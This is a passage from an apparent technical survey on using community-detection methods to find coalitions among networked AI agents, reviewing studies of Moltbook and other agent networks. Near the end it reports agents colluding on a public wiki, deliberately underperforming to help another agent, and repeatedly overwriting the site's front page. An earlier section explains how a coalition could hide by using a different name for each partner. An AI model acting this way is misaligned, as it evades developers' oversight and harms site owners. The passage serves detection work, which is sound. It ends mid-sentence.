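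Direction now affects where the walker spends its time in the two stars, with about 8 per cent at the supervisor and about 49 per cent at the hub. The best partition puts all 11 agents in one group in both cases, so an analyst has to look at the visits to tell a supervisor from a hub. For the three senders and three receivers, the highest LinkRank score is 0. Separating the senders from the receivers scores −0.19, because the score is higher for groups that the walker tends to stay in, and a walker leaving a sender nearly always lands on a receiver.

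LinkRank does better when work circulates. Kim and colleagues tested it on eight small rings of eight nodes, joined into a larger ring. Edges within each small ring had weight 1, and edges between rings had a variable weight w. Ordinary modularity started to group nodes across rings once w passed 1.9, while LinkRank recovered the small rings at every weight shown. They did not test Leicht and Newman's formula on this network, but it would have the same problem as ordinary modularity, because both give the same scores to the small rings and to the main rival partition. The scores match because every group in these partitions sends as much as it receives.

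Infomap, the best-known flow-based method, also uses a random walker, but it looks for the partition that gives the shortest description of the walk. *Maps of random walks on complex networks reveal community structure* (Rosvall and Bergstrom, 2007) compares naming nodes to naming streets on a map. Many cities can have a Main Street, because a traveller who stays in one city doesn't need to keep repeating the city's name. Likewise, if the walker tends to stay within a group, the nodes in that group can have short names that are reused in other groups. Each time the walker changes groups, the description needs one extra code for leaving the old group and another for entering the new one. In the paper's example network of 25 nodes, a walk of 71 steps took 314 bits to describe with a separate name for every node, and 243 bits with names reused across four groups.

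The method doesn't need to write out any codes. It calculates the shortest possible average description per step, which is

L = q H(Q) + Σᵢ pᵢ H(Pᵢ)

Here q is how often the walker changes groups, and H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to name the group it enters. (This Q is a list of group names, not modularity.) For each group i, pᵢ is how often the walker moves within the group or leaves it, and H(Pᵢ) is the average number of bits needed to describe such a move. Large groups need longer names for their members, and small groups make the walker change groups more often, so the shortest description balances these two effects.

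*The map equation* (Rosvall, Axelsson and Bergstrom, 2009) shows how far the map equation can differ from modularity, using a network of 16 nodes in four groups of four. At first, a random walker could follow the edges around each group. After two edges in each group were reversed, every node had only outgoing or only incoming edges, so the walker could never follow two edges in a row. The directed modularity of the four groups was 0.55 both times, but the map equation's best partition went from four groups to one.

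The three senders and three receivers have the same pattern, so the original version of Infomap puts all six agents in one group. Lambiotte and Rosvall (2011), in *Ranking and clustering of nodes in networks with smart teleportation*, found that random jumps blur the groups by creating artificial connections between them, and proposed leaving the jumps out of the description. On test networks of 1,000 nodes, this recovered the planted groups even when 70 per cent of each node's edges went outside its own group. Infomap now does this by default for directed networks, according to *Flow and random walks*, a page of its documentation. With this setting, one group of six and a division into senders and receivers tie at 1.58 bits per step, so Infomap's score does not favour treating the senders as a group.

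The default matters more for supervisors. Suppose ten supervisors each delegate to ten workers, and no worker ever replies. Every agent only sends or only receives, so the original Infomap would merge all 110 agents into one group. If we leave out the jumps, describing the walk takes about 6.6 bits per step with one group and 3.3 with the ten teams, so Infomap would return the ten teams. Directed modularity also finds the ten teams, with a score of 0.9. It would give the same partition and the same score if the workers reported to their supervisors instead.

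Both methods split a chain of agents at arbitrary points. Cutting the 101-agent pipeline discussed earlier into ten pieces gives a directed modularity of about 0.81, the same as when directions are ignored. By a rough calculation, Infomap with its current defaults would cut the chain into smaller pieces of about six agents, because this shortens the description of the walker's path from 6.6 bits per step to about 4. The walker stays in each piece for several steps, but it would stay just as long in any other six neighbouring agents.

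Flow-based methods suit some edges in an agents' log better than others. Rosvall and Bergstrom recommend them when edges represent movement, and modularity or similar methods when edges represent relationships between pairs. A random walker is a reasonable model of a document that agents pass along, but a chain of endorsements doesn't carry anything from the first agent to the last.

The walker also has no memory. A translation agent that works for two teams returns each translation to the team that asked for it, but a random walker leaving that agent might go to either team. This makes the teams look more connected than they are. Rosvall and colleagues note that one could use data on actual routes, where they exist, instead of a random walk. Agents' logs often contain such data, since an operator can trace a task from one agent to the next.

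### Grouping agents by whom they contact

All the methods so far look for agents that are densely connected or that keep a random walker among them. Malliaros and Vazirgiannis contrast dense groups with groups based on a shared pattern of connections, whose members need not be connected to each other. One of their examples is two competing companies whose websites link to the same pages and receive links from the same pages, but never link to each other. Another is almost the same as the example of three senders and three receivers.

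One way to find such groups is to count shared contacts. Rohe, Qin and Yu (2012), in *Co-clustering for directed graphs*, divide the nodes twice, once by whom they send to and once by whom they receive from. In the example, any two of the three senders share three targets, while a sender and a receiver share none. The method therefore groups the three senders by their shared targets and the three receivers by their shared sources, which directed modularity could not do.

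Two partitions can also reveal agents that receive from one part of an organisation and send to another. Rohe and colleagues looked for such people among 154 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, using only who had emailed whom and how often. In one version of the analysis, the employee whose sending and receiving patterns differed most was an energy trader. *The New York Times* had reported on recordings in which he told a power plant to shut down, the day before blackouts hit about half a million Californians. This result is only suggestive, because the emails did not include anyone outside Enron and so his calls to the plant did not affect it. In another version, the employee who stood out most was the director for regulatory and government affairs, whose job would plausibly involve passing information between departments. Rohe and colleagues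 warn that such patterns do not necessarily imply a crime.

The stochastic block model can also group agents by their pattern of contact, if it gives each direction between two groups its own edge probability. For the three senders and three receivers, that probability is 1 from the first group to the second and 0 everywhere else. We can count bits, as before, to check whether the groups are worth including. Without groups, identifying which 9 of the 30 ordered pairs have an edge takes 23.8 bits. With groups, it takes 5 bits to state who is in which group and 7.6 to state how many edges run in each direction within and between the groups. These counts determine every edge, so the total is 12.6 bits and the model groups the senders together.

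This depends on how the model treats degrees. *Oriented and Degree-generated Block Models* (Zhu, Yan and Moore, 2012) compares several versions. The usual extension of the degree-corrected model takes every node's in-degree and out-degree as given. In the example, those degrees already predict all nine edges, so every partition fits equally well, for the same reason that every partition had a directed modularity of 0. Zhu and colleagues write that "you can only use the information that you try to generate", and they propose an "oriented" version that takes only each node's total degree as given and models the direction of each edge. Under this version, the example graph is about 262,000 times as probable with the senders and receivers in separate groups as with all six agents in one.

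The oriented model is still a strange choice for finding coalitions whose members talk to each other. Zhu and colleagues point out that the part of the model that explains edge directions favours groups with as few internal edges as possible. The model is better suited to finding roles, such as adjective and noun in an English text, where adjectives usually come before nouns.

An operator needs to identify roles to tell the supervisor from the hub. A plain directed block model puts the agent in the middle of each star in one group and the other ten in another. The probability of an edge from the middle agent to each of the others is 1 for the supervisor, while for the hub the probability is 1 in the opposite direction. In the chain, no two agents share a sender or a target, so counting shared contacts gives no reason to group any of them, which is a better result than splitting the chain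 into ten arbitrary pieces.

However, a shared pattern of contact is weak evidence of a coalition. Three copies of the same agent that each send results to the same three reviewers produce the same graph as three agents that conspire to endorse the same three proposals. As with shared files, the pattern is stronger evidence if few other agents contact the same targets and the operator did not assign those targets.

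## What happens when agents belong to several groups, or the groups change?

Modularity maximisation puts each agent in one group for the whole period the log covers. Many agents don't belong to one fixed group. A supervisor may run three teams, a reviewer may check the work of two, and a broker may pass information between teams that have no other contact. Teams also form and dissolve during that period, and some agents exist for only a few minutes.

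### One agent in two groups

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 exchange messages with one another, and so do agents 3, 4 and 5. The graph is two triangles that share agent 3. It has six edges, and agent 3 has degree 4 while the others have degree 2. Putting agent 3 with agents 1 and 2 keeps four of the six edges inside groups, so Q = 4/6 − (8² + 4²)/12² = 0.111. Putting it with agents 4 and 5 gives the same score. A single group of five scores 0, and so does leaving agent 3 alone between two pairs. Two partitions therefore tie for the best score, and each breaks up a triangle because no partition can put agent 3 in both groups.

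Repeated runs would reveal part of the problem, because agent 3 would join one pair in some runs and the other pair in the rest. But an agent with only weak ties to both groups would switch too, so switching alone doesn't identify a supervisor.

The problem gets worse when most agents belong to several teams. If every agent works in three teams of six, it has 5 partners in any one team and about 10 in the other two. Ahn, Bagrow and Lehmann (2009) point out in *Link communities reveal multi-scale complexity in networks* that such groups can have many more external edges than internal ones, which contradicts the usual idea of a community.

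### Degrees of membership

Nicosia, Mangioni and colleagues (2008), in *Extending the definition of modularity to directed graphs with overlapping communities*, let each node belong to several groups by different amounts, which add up to 1. Agent 3 could be half in each triangle. For an undirected graph, their score is

Q_ov = (1/2L) Σ_c Σᵢⱼ [F(aᵢ, aⱼ) Aᵢⱼ − f(aᵢ) f(aⱼ) kᵢkⱼ/2L]

where aᵢ is agent i's degree of membership in group c. The function F combines the memberships of two agents into a membership for the edge between them, and f(aᵢ) is the average of F(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all agents j.

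The analyst has to choose F, and Nicosia and colleagues call its definition "somewhat arbitrary". They mention multiplying the two memberships, averaging them, or taking the larger one. The table shows the resulting scores for the two triangles, and for the eight agents in two teams from the earlier example.

| Choice of F | Agent 3 in one triangle | Agent 3 half in each | The two teams | {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 7, 8} |
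| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.489 | 0.542 | 0.798 | 0.183 |
| Average | 0.464 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Larger | 0.222 | 0.258 | −0.048 | 0.567 |

All three choices give a higher score when agent 3 is shared, but only the product passes the second test. With the average, the first term adds up to the group's total degree wherever the edges run, so the score doesn't distinguish the real teams from a bad split. Taking the larger membership is worse because an edge between two groups counts in full for both, which rewards cutting edges. Nicosia and colleagues got the best results in their experiments from a product of two S-shaped curves. If the curves are steep, this gives almost the same scores as the plain product in these examples.

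The scores aren't comparable with ordinary modularity, which gives 0.111 to the partition that scores 0.489 here. *Community detection in graphs* describes a simpler alternative from Shen and colleagues, in which an edge counts for less when its ends belong to more groups. Splitting agent 3's contribution equally between the triangles gives a score of 0.167. When no agent is shared, this version gives the same score as ordinary modularity, so the gain from 0.111 to 0.167 fairly measures how much sharing agent 3 improves the description.

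Nicosia and colleagues also tested their method on about sixty engineering students in Catania, who named their friends. The university had divided the students by surname into two classes that took no courses together, but the best result put about a third of the students in both groups. The researchers' explanation is that the students had been in three classes in their first year, and some friendships within the middle one survived when the university broke it up. This is plausible, but they found the explanation only after seeing the result, and they don't report whether the students placed in both groups came from that class.

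### Cliques, edges and mixed membership

*Uncovering the overlapping community structure of complex networks in nature and society*, by Palla, Derényi and colleagues, defines communities by clique percolation, which doesn't use a score. A k-clique is a set of k nodes that are all linked to each other. Two k-cliques are adjacent if they share k − 1 nodes, and a community consists of all the k-cliques that can be reached from one another through adjacent ones.

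With k = 3, the cliques are triangles. The two triangles in the example share only one agent and would need to share two to be adjacent, so the method returns two communities, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, with agent 3 in both. With k = 2, it returns all five agents as one community, and with k = 4 it returns nothing. The method can leave agents out, which is useful for finding coalitions because many agents in a deployment probably don't belong to one.

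The method is very sensitive to single edges. If agent 2 sends one message to agent 4, agents 2, 3 and 4 form a triangle adjacent to both of the original triangles, so all five agents become one community. Palla and colleagues reduce this problem by dropping edges below a threshold weight, which they lower until the largest community is twice the size of the second largest. Random contact can also merge communities. *Clique percolation in random networks* shows that above a critical density, most cliques in a random graph merge into one giant community. For 80 agents and k = 3, this happens once agents average more than about six partners.

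Clique percolation can also miss groups. If three writers each exchange messages with the same three reviewers, the six agents have 9 of the 15 possible edges but no triangles, so the method finds no group at k = 3.

Ahn and colleagues group edges instead of nodes. They argue that a person has family, colleagues and friends, but any one link usually exists for one main reason. To measure the similarity of two edges that share a node, they take the two nodes at the other ends and divide the number of neighbours those nodes have in common by the number of distinct neighbours they have in total, counting each node as its own neighbour.

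In the example, the edges from agent 3 to agents 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, because agents 1 and 2 have the same neighbours. Other pairs of edges within a triangle have a similarity of 0.6, and pairs from different triangles have a similarity of 0.2. The method merges the most similar edges first and stops where the groups are most densely linked, on a scale where 1 means every group is a clique. The two triangles score 1, while a single group containing all the edges scores 0.33. Agent 3 has edges in both triangles, so it belongs to both groups.

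The extra message from agent 2 to agent 4 causes an error here too. The merging procedure no longer finds the two triangles, and its best result is one group with a density score of 0.5. Keeping the triangles and leaving the new edge by itself would score 0.86, but the procedure never considers this grouping. Ahn and colleagues mention that one can maximise the density score directly, which would avoid the error.

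They compared their method with clique percolation, Infomap and a modularity algorithm on 11 networks, judging the results against information such as the known functions of proteins. Their method had the best overall result on every network. However, two of their four measures give higher scores for finding overlap, which puts methods that assign each node to only one group at a disadvantage.

Another way to group edges is to maximise modularity on a line graph, where each node represents an edge of the original graph and two nodes are linked if their edges share an agent. *Line Graphs, Link Partitions and Overlapping Communities* (2009) uses the two triangles as an example and again puts the central node in both groups. An agent with k edges produces k(k − 1)/2 links in the line graph, so a supervisor with 100 contacts produces 4,950. Popular tools cause the same problem in a projection,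 and dividing each link's weight by k − 1 helps here too. In the two-triangle example, it raises the modularity of the two groups of edges from 0.10 to 0.28.

Mixed-membership block models extend the stochastic block model by giving each agent a probability of acting as a member of each group. For every possible edge, the model draws a group for each of the two agents from that agent's probabilities, and the two groups determine how likely the edge is. Suppose that two agents always link when their drawn groups match and never link otherwise. If the other four agents each belong entirely to one group, the two triangles are most probable when agent 3 has a probability of one half for each group.

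This model has an awkward consequence for supervisors, because it expects an agent that is half in each team to contact only half of each team. Agent 3 contacts everyone. An ordinary block model with the groups {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5} predicts every edge exactly, by giving agent 3 a role of its own. For a supervisor or broker, that may be the more useful answer. (With only five agents, stating the three groups takes 7.9 bits, which is more than the 7.7 needed to describe the edges without groups, so neither model is worth fitting to a graph this small.)

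If each message in the agents' logs includes a task or conversation identifier, an analyst can sort a supervisor's messages by task instead of inferring the groups from the graph.

### Groups that change over time

Combining a whole log into one graph can make groups appear to overlap when they never did at any one time, much as the students' old friendships did. If an operator moves half of a team to a new project at noon, the day's graph shows two groups with several members in common. An analyst can avoid this by building a separate graph for each hour. But partitioning each graph separately doesn't show which group at eleven o'clock continues a group from ten.

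Mucha, Richardson and colleagues (2009), in *Community Structure in Time-Dependent, Multiscale, and Multiplex Networks*, partition all the windows together. Each window is a layer with its own copy of every agent, and an extra edge of weight ω links each agent's copies in neighbouring windows. The score is

Q = (1/2μ) Σᵢⱼₛᵣ {[Aᵢⱼₛ − γₛ kᵢₛkⱼₛ/2Lₛ] δₛᵣ + δᵢⱼ Cⱼₛᵣ} δ(gᵢₛ, gⱼᵣ)

Here s and r are windows, Aᵢⱼₛ is the weight of the edge between agents i and j in window s, and gᵢₛ is agent i's group in that window. The first part, which applies only when s and r are the same window, is ordinary modularity. In the second part, which applies only when i and j are the same agent, Cⱼₛᵣ is ω if windows s and r are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The total strength, 2μ, includes the extra edges.

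In *Community detection in temporal multilayer networks, with an application to correlation networks*, Bazzi, Porter and colleagues (2015) show that this is a trade-off. The score adds up the surplus of edges inside groups in every window, plus 2ω each time an agent stays in the same group from one window to the next. When ω = 0, the windows are independent, and when ω is high enough, no agent changes group.

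One example has eight nodes in two teams of four, over ten windows. In window 3, agent 5 stops contacting its own team and contacts two members of the other team instead. In window 6, it contacts all four. Each edge is compared with a constant expected weight rather than one based on degree. Moving agent 5 to the other team for window 3 raises the surplus by about 3.3, but agent 5 then changes group twice, on leaving and on returning, which subtracts 4ω. The method therefore reports the switch only if ω is below 0.83. The switch in window 6 raises the surplus by about 7.2, so the method reports it until ω reaches 1.8.

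In effect, ω is a penalty for each change of group, and it is the same however long the change lasts. If the weaker switch lasted three windows, it would therefore be detectable up to an ω of about 2.5. A switch in the final window involves only one change of group, which doubles the limit. A coalition that meets briefly in the middle of a log is the hardest to detect, unless its members contact each other intensively.

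A high ω can also reveal a lasting membership that no single window shows. In another example from Bazzi and colleagues, a node links in each of three windows to all three members of a different group and to the same two members of a fourth group. Analysing the windows separately puts the node in a different group each time, but once ω exceeds 1.5, it belongs to the fourth group throughout. An agent that helps a new team every hour while staying in contact with the same two partners would produce this pattern, and an investigator might care more about the two partners.

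Vaiana and Muldoon (2018), in *Resolution Limits for Detecting Community Change in Multilayer Networks*, derive a limit on ω for detecting that separate groups have merged. Above it, the method wrongly reports that they were together from the start. Suppose two cliques of five agents have no contact in one window and form a clique of ten in the next. If the first window has 1,000 edges in total, their formula requires an ω below 0.04 at the standard resolution. With 100 edges, the limit is 0.4. The limit falls as the rest of the deployment gets busier, as it does for the ordinary resolution limit. (In their own example, groups of three and seven nodes merge, and they give a limit of 0.6γ. Their formula gives 1.4γ, because it divides by the number of nodes outside the larger group, which is three rather than seven.)

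For agents that are inactive before they merge, the limit is zero, so any positive ω extends their later group back into windows where they did nothing. An auditor could then conclude that a coalition existed hours before its members first made contact. In their analysis of United States Senate voting, Mucha and colleagues avoid part of this problem by linking senators to themselves only between consecutive two-year Congresses in which they served. Someone analysing agent logs could likewise leave out an agent's copy in any window where it was idle.

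There is no general rule for choosing ω. Mucha and colleagues also applied their method to 1,640 university students, using four kinds of relationship as layers instead of time windows. They found 1,036 communities at ω = 0, 122 at ω = 0.1 and 16 at ω = 1, where each student was in the same community in all four layers. It seems sensible to try many values and record the ones at which each group appears, since Bazzi and colleagues find that stronger changes still appear at higher values.

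The analyst must also choose the length of the windows. If agents 1 and 2 talk in the morning, 2 and 3 at noon, and 1 and 3 in the evening, a one-day window shows a triangle, although the three were never in contact at the same time. With one-hour windows, a slow conversation may never appear as a group. *Longitudinal Modularity, a Modularity for Link Streams* (2024) avoids windows by defining modularity directly on interactions with timestamps. *Discovering Communities in Continuous-Time Temporal Networks by Optimizing L-Modularity* (2025) describes a way to maximise it. The analyst no longer has to choose a window length, but must still set ω, a parameter that penalises nodes for switching communities.

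### Agents with several names

Linking an agent to itself over time requires identifying it at each point. This is easy for senators but harder for AI agents, because operators can copy, rename and restart them.

Suppose the log records one agent under two names, with its edges divided between them. Modularity depends only on the total number of edges and on each group's internal edges and total degree, so Q doesn't change if both names are in the agent's old group. Every partition of the original graph is still possible with the same score, and there are new ones that separate the two names, so splitting an agent can raise the maximum Q but never lower it. Merging agents can only lower the maximum or leave it unchanged, provided that messages between them still count as edges from the new node to itself.

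Suppose agent 3 in the two triangles uses one name with agents 1 and 2 and another with agents 4 and 5. The graph becomes two separate triangles, and the maximum Q rises from 0.111 to 0.5, although the agents' messages are the same. If the operator knows that both names belong to one agent, the new partition describes the groups better than the original did, because it places agent 3 in both.

If agent 3 instead contacts agents 1 and 4, restarts under a new name, and then contacts agents 2 and 5, the graph becomes a ring of six nodes. The ring has no triangles, so clique percolation would find no communities at k = 3. Several partitions of the ring tie for the maximum Q of 0.167.

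Merging two agents into one causes the opposite error. Two triangles of agents may have no contact, but the log may store one member of each under the same name. The graph is then the original pair of triangles with a shared agent. The maximum Q falls from 0.5 to 0.111, and the log appears to contain a broker that doesn't exist.

A coalition could hide by using extra names. Suppose five agents all exchange messages with one another, and each uses a different name for each partner. Their ten edges would then appear as ten separate pairs. If there were no other agents, the maximum Q would rise from 0 to 0.9, even though the graph would no longer show the group of five.

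Sub-agents can distort the graph even when no agent is hiding anything. A sub-agent that contacts only its creator has a single edge, and modularity maximisation reasonably puts it in its creator's group, but the extra edges can bring groups elsewhere under the resolution limit. Suppose a deployment with 200 edges includes two cliques of five agents, with one edge between them and one edge from each clique to the rest of the graph. Maximising modularity keeps the cliques apart. If agents elsewhere create 100 sub-agents with one edge each, the total rises to 300 edges, and merging the two cliques now raises Q, as it does whenever the total exceeds 242.

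One precaution is to build the graph twice, once with every running copy as a separate node and once with each sub-agent merged into its creator, and look for groups that appear in both. Merging every copy of the same base model would go too far, because a swarm of 80 agents built on one model would become a single node even if the agents had different tasks and rarely interacted.

The second graph requires a record of who created whom. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent in a controlled market, including those that other agents create, an unforgeable cryptographic identifier tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. They also want reputation systems that resist Sybil attacks, in which one party pretends to be many. These measures would help inside such a market, but not on an open site like the wiki that Murtuza studied, where the number of names may differ from the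 number of agents.

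## What has community detection found in networks of AI agents?

Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a site much like Reddit that launched on 28 January 2026. AI agents post in topic forums and comment on or upvote each other's posts, while the site's rules allow people only to watch. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. Its posts and comments are public, so researchers could build interaction graphs of thousands of agents without access to any company's logs.

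Nobody knows how many of the accounts were agents acting on their own. Price and colleagues cite a security flaw, reported within days of the launch, that suggested the site barely checked whether an agent or a person ran an account. They therefore make no claims about who ran an account or the intent behind it.

Even a genuine agent may not have chosen whom it interacted with. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues explain in *Form Without Function* (2026) that agents fetched an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and worked through it step by step, checking the feed and sometimes commenting on a post or writing one. An edge between two agents may therefore mean only that one was working through the file when the other's post was in the feed.

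### One site, four modularity scores

Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from 15,083 accounts, covering the site's first 12 days. They built two kinds of graph. The weighted projection described earlier links agents that posted in the same forum, and the other kind has an edge from the author of a comment to the author of the post. They looked for communities in several versions of these graphs.

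| Graph | Agents | γ | Communities | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared forums, heaviest 10 per cent of edges | 9,999 | 2 | 79 | 0.653 |
| Comments, ignoring direction | 14,067 | 2 | 56 | 0.299 |
| Shared forums, 100 agents with the highest strength | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Shared forums with at most 100 members | 804 | 1 | 99 | 0.90 |

All four scores are for the same site over the same 12 days, so a modularity score for Moltbook means little without the graph and the value of γ. Scores at γ = 2 aren't comparable with those at γ = 1, because the formula subtracts the null-model term twice at γ = 2, and the same partition therefore always scores lower.

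Price and colleagues raised γ to 2 because the standard setting produced a few very large communities, dominated by agents that had posted in the general forum. This only partly helped, as the largest of the 79 communities still had 7,291 of the 9,999 agents, while the median community had four. An investigator looking for a short list of suspects would get one group too big to examine and dozens of tiny ones. The researchers recommend that later work try a range of values for γ.

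The score of 0.90 is high in large part because the projection turns every small forum into a clique. If no agent had posted in more than one of these forums, the graph would consist of separate cliques, and its modularity would be close to 1 even if the agents had never read each other's posts. Across the whole site, 88 per cent of the agents that posted used only one forum. The usual rewiring test would be too easy to pass, because rewiring breaks up the cliques. A fairer test would shuffle which agents posted in which forums and then link the agents again.

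Posting in the same forum is also weak evidence that agents share an interest. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days and found that 92.5 per cent of forums contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. Almost 98 per cent of agents never posted in a forum that matched their own profile.

Comments are closer to actual contact between agents, and the communities in the comment graph were much weaker. About 70 per cent of its edges ran between communities, compared with 35 per cent in the larger shared-forum graph. The contact was almost entirely one-way, as only 520 of the 108,512 pairs of agents joined by a comment had commented on each other's posts (the reciprocity of about 1 per cent mentioned earlier). Price and colleagues removed the edge directions before running the Louvain method, so the communities don't reflect this one-way pattern.

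The true reciprocity is probably higher, because the site returned at most 100 comments per post and the data left out replies to comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 per cent over a longer period, which they compare with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms.

### Fourteen accounts promoting one cryptocurrency

The community most like a coalition in these studies is a group of 14 accounts in the 100-agent graph. All of them promoted the cryptocurrency Nano (ticker symbol XNO), under names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot. They posted in the same narrow set of cryptocurrency forums, so nearly every pair had an edge. The Leiden algorithm put these 14 accounts, and no others, in one community.

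The 14 accounts clearly had the same message, but the public data doesn't show whether they coordinated. One person may have run them all. Several enthusiasts may each have set up an agent to promote a currency they liked, without knowing about one another. Or the agents may have found each other and agreed to spread the word. Any of these would produce the same near-clique, because posting in the same forums is enough to create the edges. Price and colleagues don't say whether the 14 commented on each other's posts, and the site doesn't reveal who upvoted what.

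The way the researchers chose the 100 agents also made it easier for such a group to appear. With their weighting, each shared forum adds 1 to an agent's strength, so the 100 agents with the highest strength are those that posted in the most forums. This selection is likely to include accounts that spread an advertisement widely, and it would exclude a coalition that kept to one quiet forum.

It isn't clear how much the network analysis added here. A search for "XNO" in the list of account names would have found at least some of the group. The researchers also grouped posts by their wording, without using a graph, and found a cluster of 172 posts about Nano. The graph added the finding that the accounts kept to the same forums and stood apart from the other agents in the core.

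Sorting by wording also showed that the title "Help my dream come true - uwu queen" appeared 413 times, in posts centred on a persona called MizukiAI. Price and colleagues consider this consistent with a coordinated campaign. If a single account wrote all the posts, however, it would be one node in the interaction graph, and no community detection method could identify it as a group.

### Are Moltbook's groups more than chance?

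Of these studies, only *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) compares the modularity of Moltbook's network with that of rewired graphs. Hou and Ji downloaded every post available on the morning of 2 February and drew an edge from each commenting agent to the author of the post or comment it answered. The graph had 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed edges.

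They then ignored the direction of the edges and maximised modularity with a greedy algorithm older than Louvain. It starts with each agent in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises Q the most. They ran the same analysis on rewired graphs in which every agent kept its number of incoming and outgoing edges. The real graph had substantially higher modularity than the rewired ones, and its communities were more equal in size. This is good evidence that the groups do not result only from a few very active accounts.

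It is much weaker evidence that agents preferred certain partners, because rewiring ignores time and topic. A rewired graph can link an agent that was active only on the first day with one that joined on the last. This would rarely happen on the real site, where, in Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that when a post got any comments, the first usually arrived within a minute. Agents active at the same moment would therefore tend to end up in the same community, even if every comment was automatic. A stricter test would swap edges only between comments made in the same forum and the same hour.

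Two of Hou and Ji's other results are also hard to reconcile. They report more clustering than in the rewired graphs, which should mean more triangles, because rewiring barely changes the agents' degrees. But they found fewer triangles than expected when they counted three-agent patterns in a random sample of 5,000 agents. The sample may have missed some of the few very active agents that are part of most triangles.

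Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, analysed a slightly later snapshot, with 22,021 agents and 209,504 directed edges. They name Louvain as their method, but in their results they describe "greedy modularity optimization", which found 109 communities. They also tried label propagation, in which each agent repeatedly adopts the most common label among its neighbours, and found only 18. They suggest that the smaller communities are specialised groups within the larger ones, which is possible. But two algorithms can also disagree this much on a graph without clear groups, and they report neither a modularity score nor a comparison with rewired graphs.

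Li and colleagues also found a reciprocity of 12.9 per cent, more than ten times the figure Price and colleagues reported. Part of the difference is probably that Li and colleagues count replies to comments, so two agents that argue under someone else's post have a mutual edge. They would have no edge in a graph that links commenters only to whoever wrote the post.

A much smaller study by Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), used 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. They obtained a modularity score of 0.352 using Gephi, whose modularity function uses the Louvain method. They interpret this as a relatively weak division into communities, though it would be a sign of real groups by the 0.3 rule of thumb discussed earlier.

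Neither reading is reliable, because chance alone could explain the score of 0.352. The density and average degree that Ting and colleagues report imply a graph of about 380 agents with roughly four partners each. By the formula for random graphs given earlier, chance could produce a modularity of about 0.55 in such a graph. If they counted each edge at only one end, as some software does for directed graphs, the agents had about eight partners each and chance could produce about 0.35. The formula is only a rough guide, but the score on its own is not evidence of groups in this graph.

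### A trust network known only from metadata

Moltbook's posts are public, but agents can use channels that outsiders cannot read. In *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks*, Calin (2026) studied one of these channels, the Pilot Protocol, which gives agents addresses and carries encrypted messages between them. Two agents can communicate only after a handshake that records mutual trust. On 11 February 2026, the network's registry listed 626 agents and 1,567 trust links between different agents. Calin could see these links and the labels agents had given themselves, but not the messages.

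Calin did not maximise modularity. The main evidence for groups is the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two partners of the same agent are also linked to each other. It averaged 0.373, about 47 times as high as in a random graph with the same number of agents and edges. Calin also reports clusters of agents with similar functions, such as data analysis or career advice, found by sorting the agents' labels by meaning without using the trust links. Calin leaves for later research whether agents with similar labels trust each other more often.

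The study describes the network as a society that formed itself, in which most of the agents discovered and installed the protocol without human direction, then decided for themselves whom to trust. Calin's company, Vulture Labs, built the protocol and runs the network, so it has an interest in this account. The study acknowledges that people deployed some of the agents by hand, and that the metadata does not distinguish these from the rest.

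A simpler explanation for much of the structure is the way the agents were set up. Many trust links join agents with adjacent or nearly adjacent addresses, which the registry assigns in order of registration. Calin compares this to people befriending their neighbours. But 401 of the 626 agents also had a trust link to themselves, which no agent needs in order to communicate. Calin suggests that automated set-up scripts may have worked through a list of peers that included the agent itself. If an operator registered a batch of agents together and a script made each of them trust the rest, that would also explain the links between adjacent addresses.

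High clustering doesn't show that a network contains groups, because registration order alone could produce it. In the ring of 200 agents described earlier, each agent deals only with its nearest neighbours. The ring has no groups, yet its clustering coefficient is 0.5, higher than the Pilot Protocol's. Maximising modularity on a ring ordered by registration would divide it into blocks of agents that registered at about the same time. Even a random graph with 626 agents and an average of five partners each can reach a modularity of about 0.50.

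The times of the handshakes would help distinguish the two explanations, since a script would probably complete a batch within seconds, but Calin had only a single snapshot, which doesn't show them. The snapshot also doesn't show how much agents used their links, and some pairs that trust each other may never have exchanged a message.

### Thousands of agents on a small wiki

The best-documented case of coordination among deployed agents was discovered without any network analysis. Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd told Reuters that they found the activity in late August 2026 while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. On 4 September, they and two colleagues, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the report *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which Willison (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public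 wikis*.

The site was DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. According to the investigators' report, agents that described themselves as OpenAI models doing web research used it to share answers to questions that came in timed rounds. In at least one case, an agent sacrificed its own performance to send information to another that had fallen behind. The investigators could not tell whether the task was part of the models' training or a test of their abilities.

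A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and spent weeks removing them by hand, averaging about 100 pages a day. Agents kept overwriting the wiki's front page, and the moderator restored it at least nine times.

The investigators call this collusion, meaning cooperation that gives agents an advantage on their task in a way the developers didn't intend. They base this on the content of the messages, in which the agents stated their purpose, so nobody had to infer a common purpose from the pattern of contacts.

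The investigators counted more than 3,700 names, though the number of agents may have been different. Within a week, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers had found agents posting messages and sharing data on sites other than DseWiki. A graph built from DseWiki alone would leave out any contact on these sites.

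### A false positive on the wiki, and its correction

The investigators released the wiki's edit history, and Murtuza used it to measure how much the agents coordinated. He made errors that anyone building an interaction graph from logs could make, though he did not use modularity.

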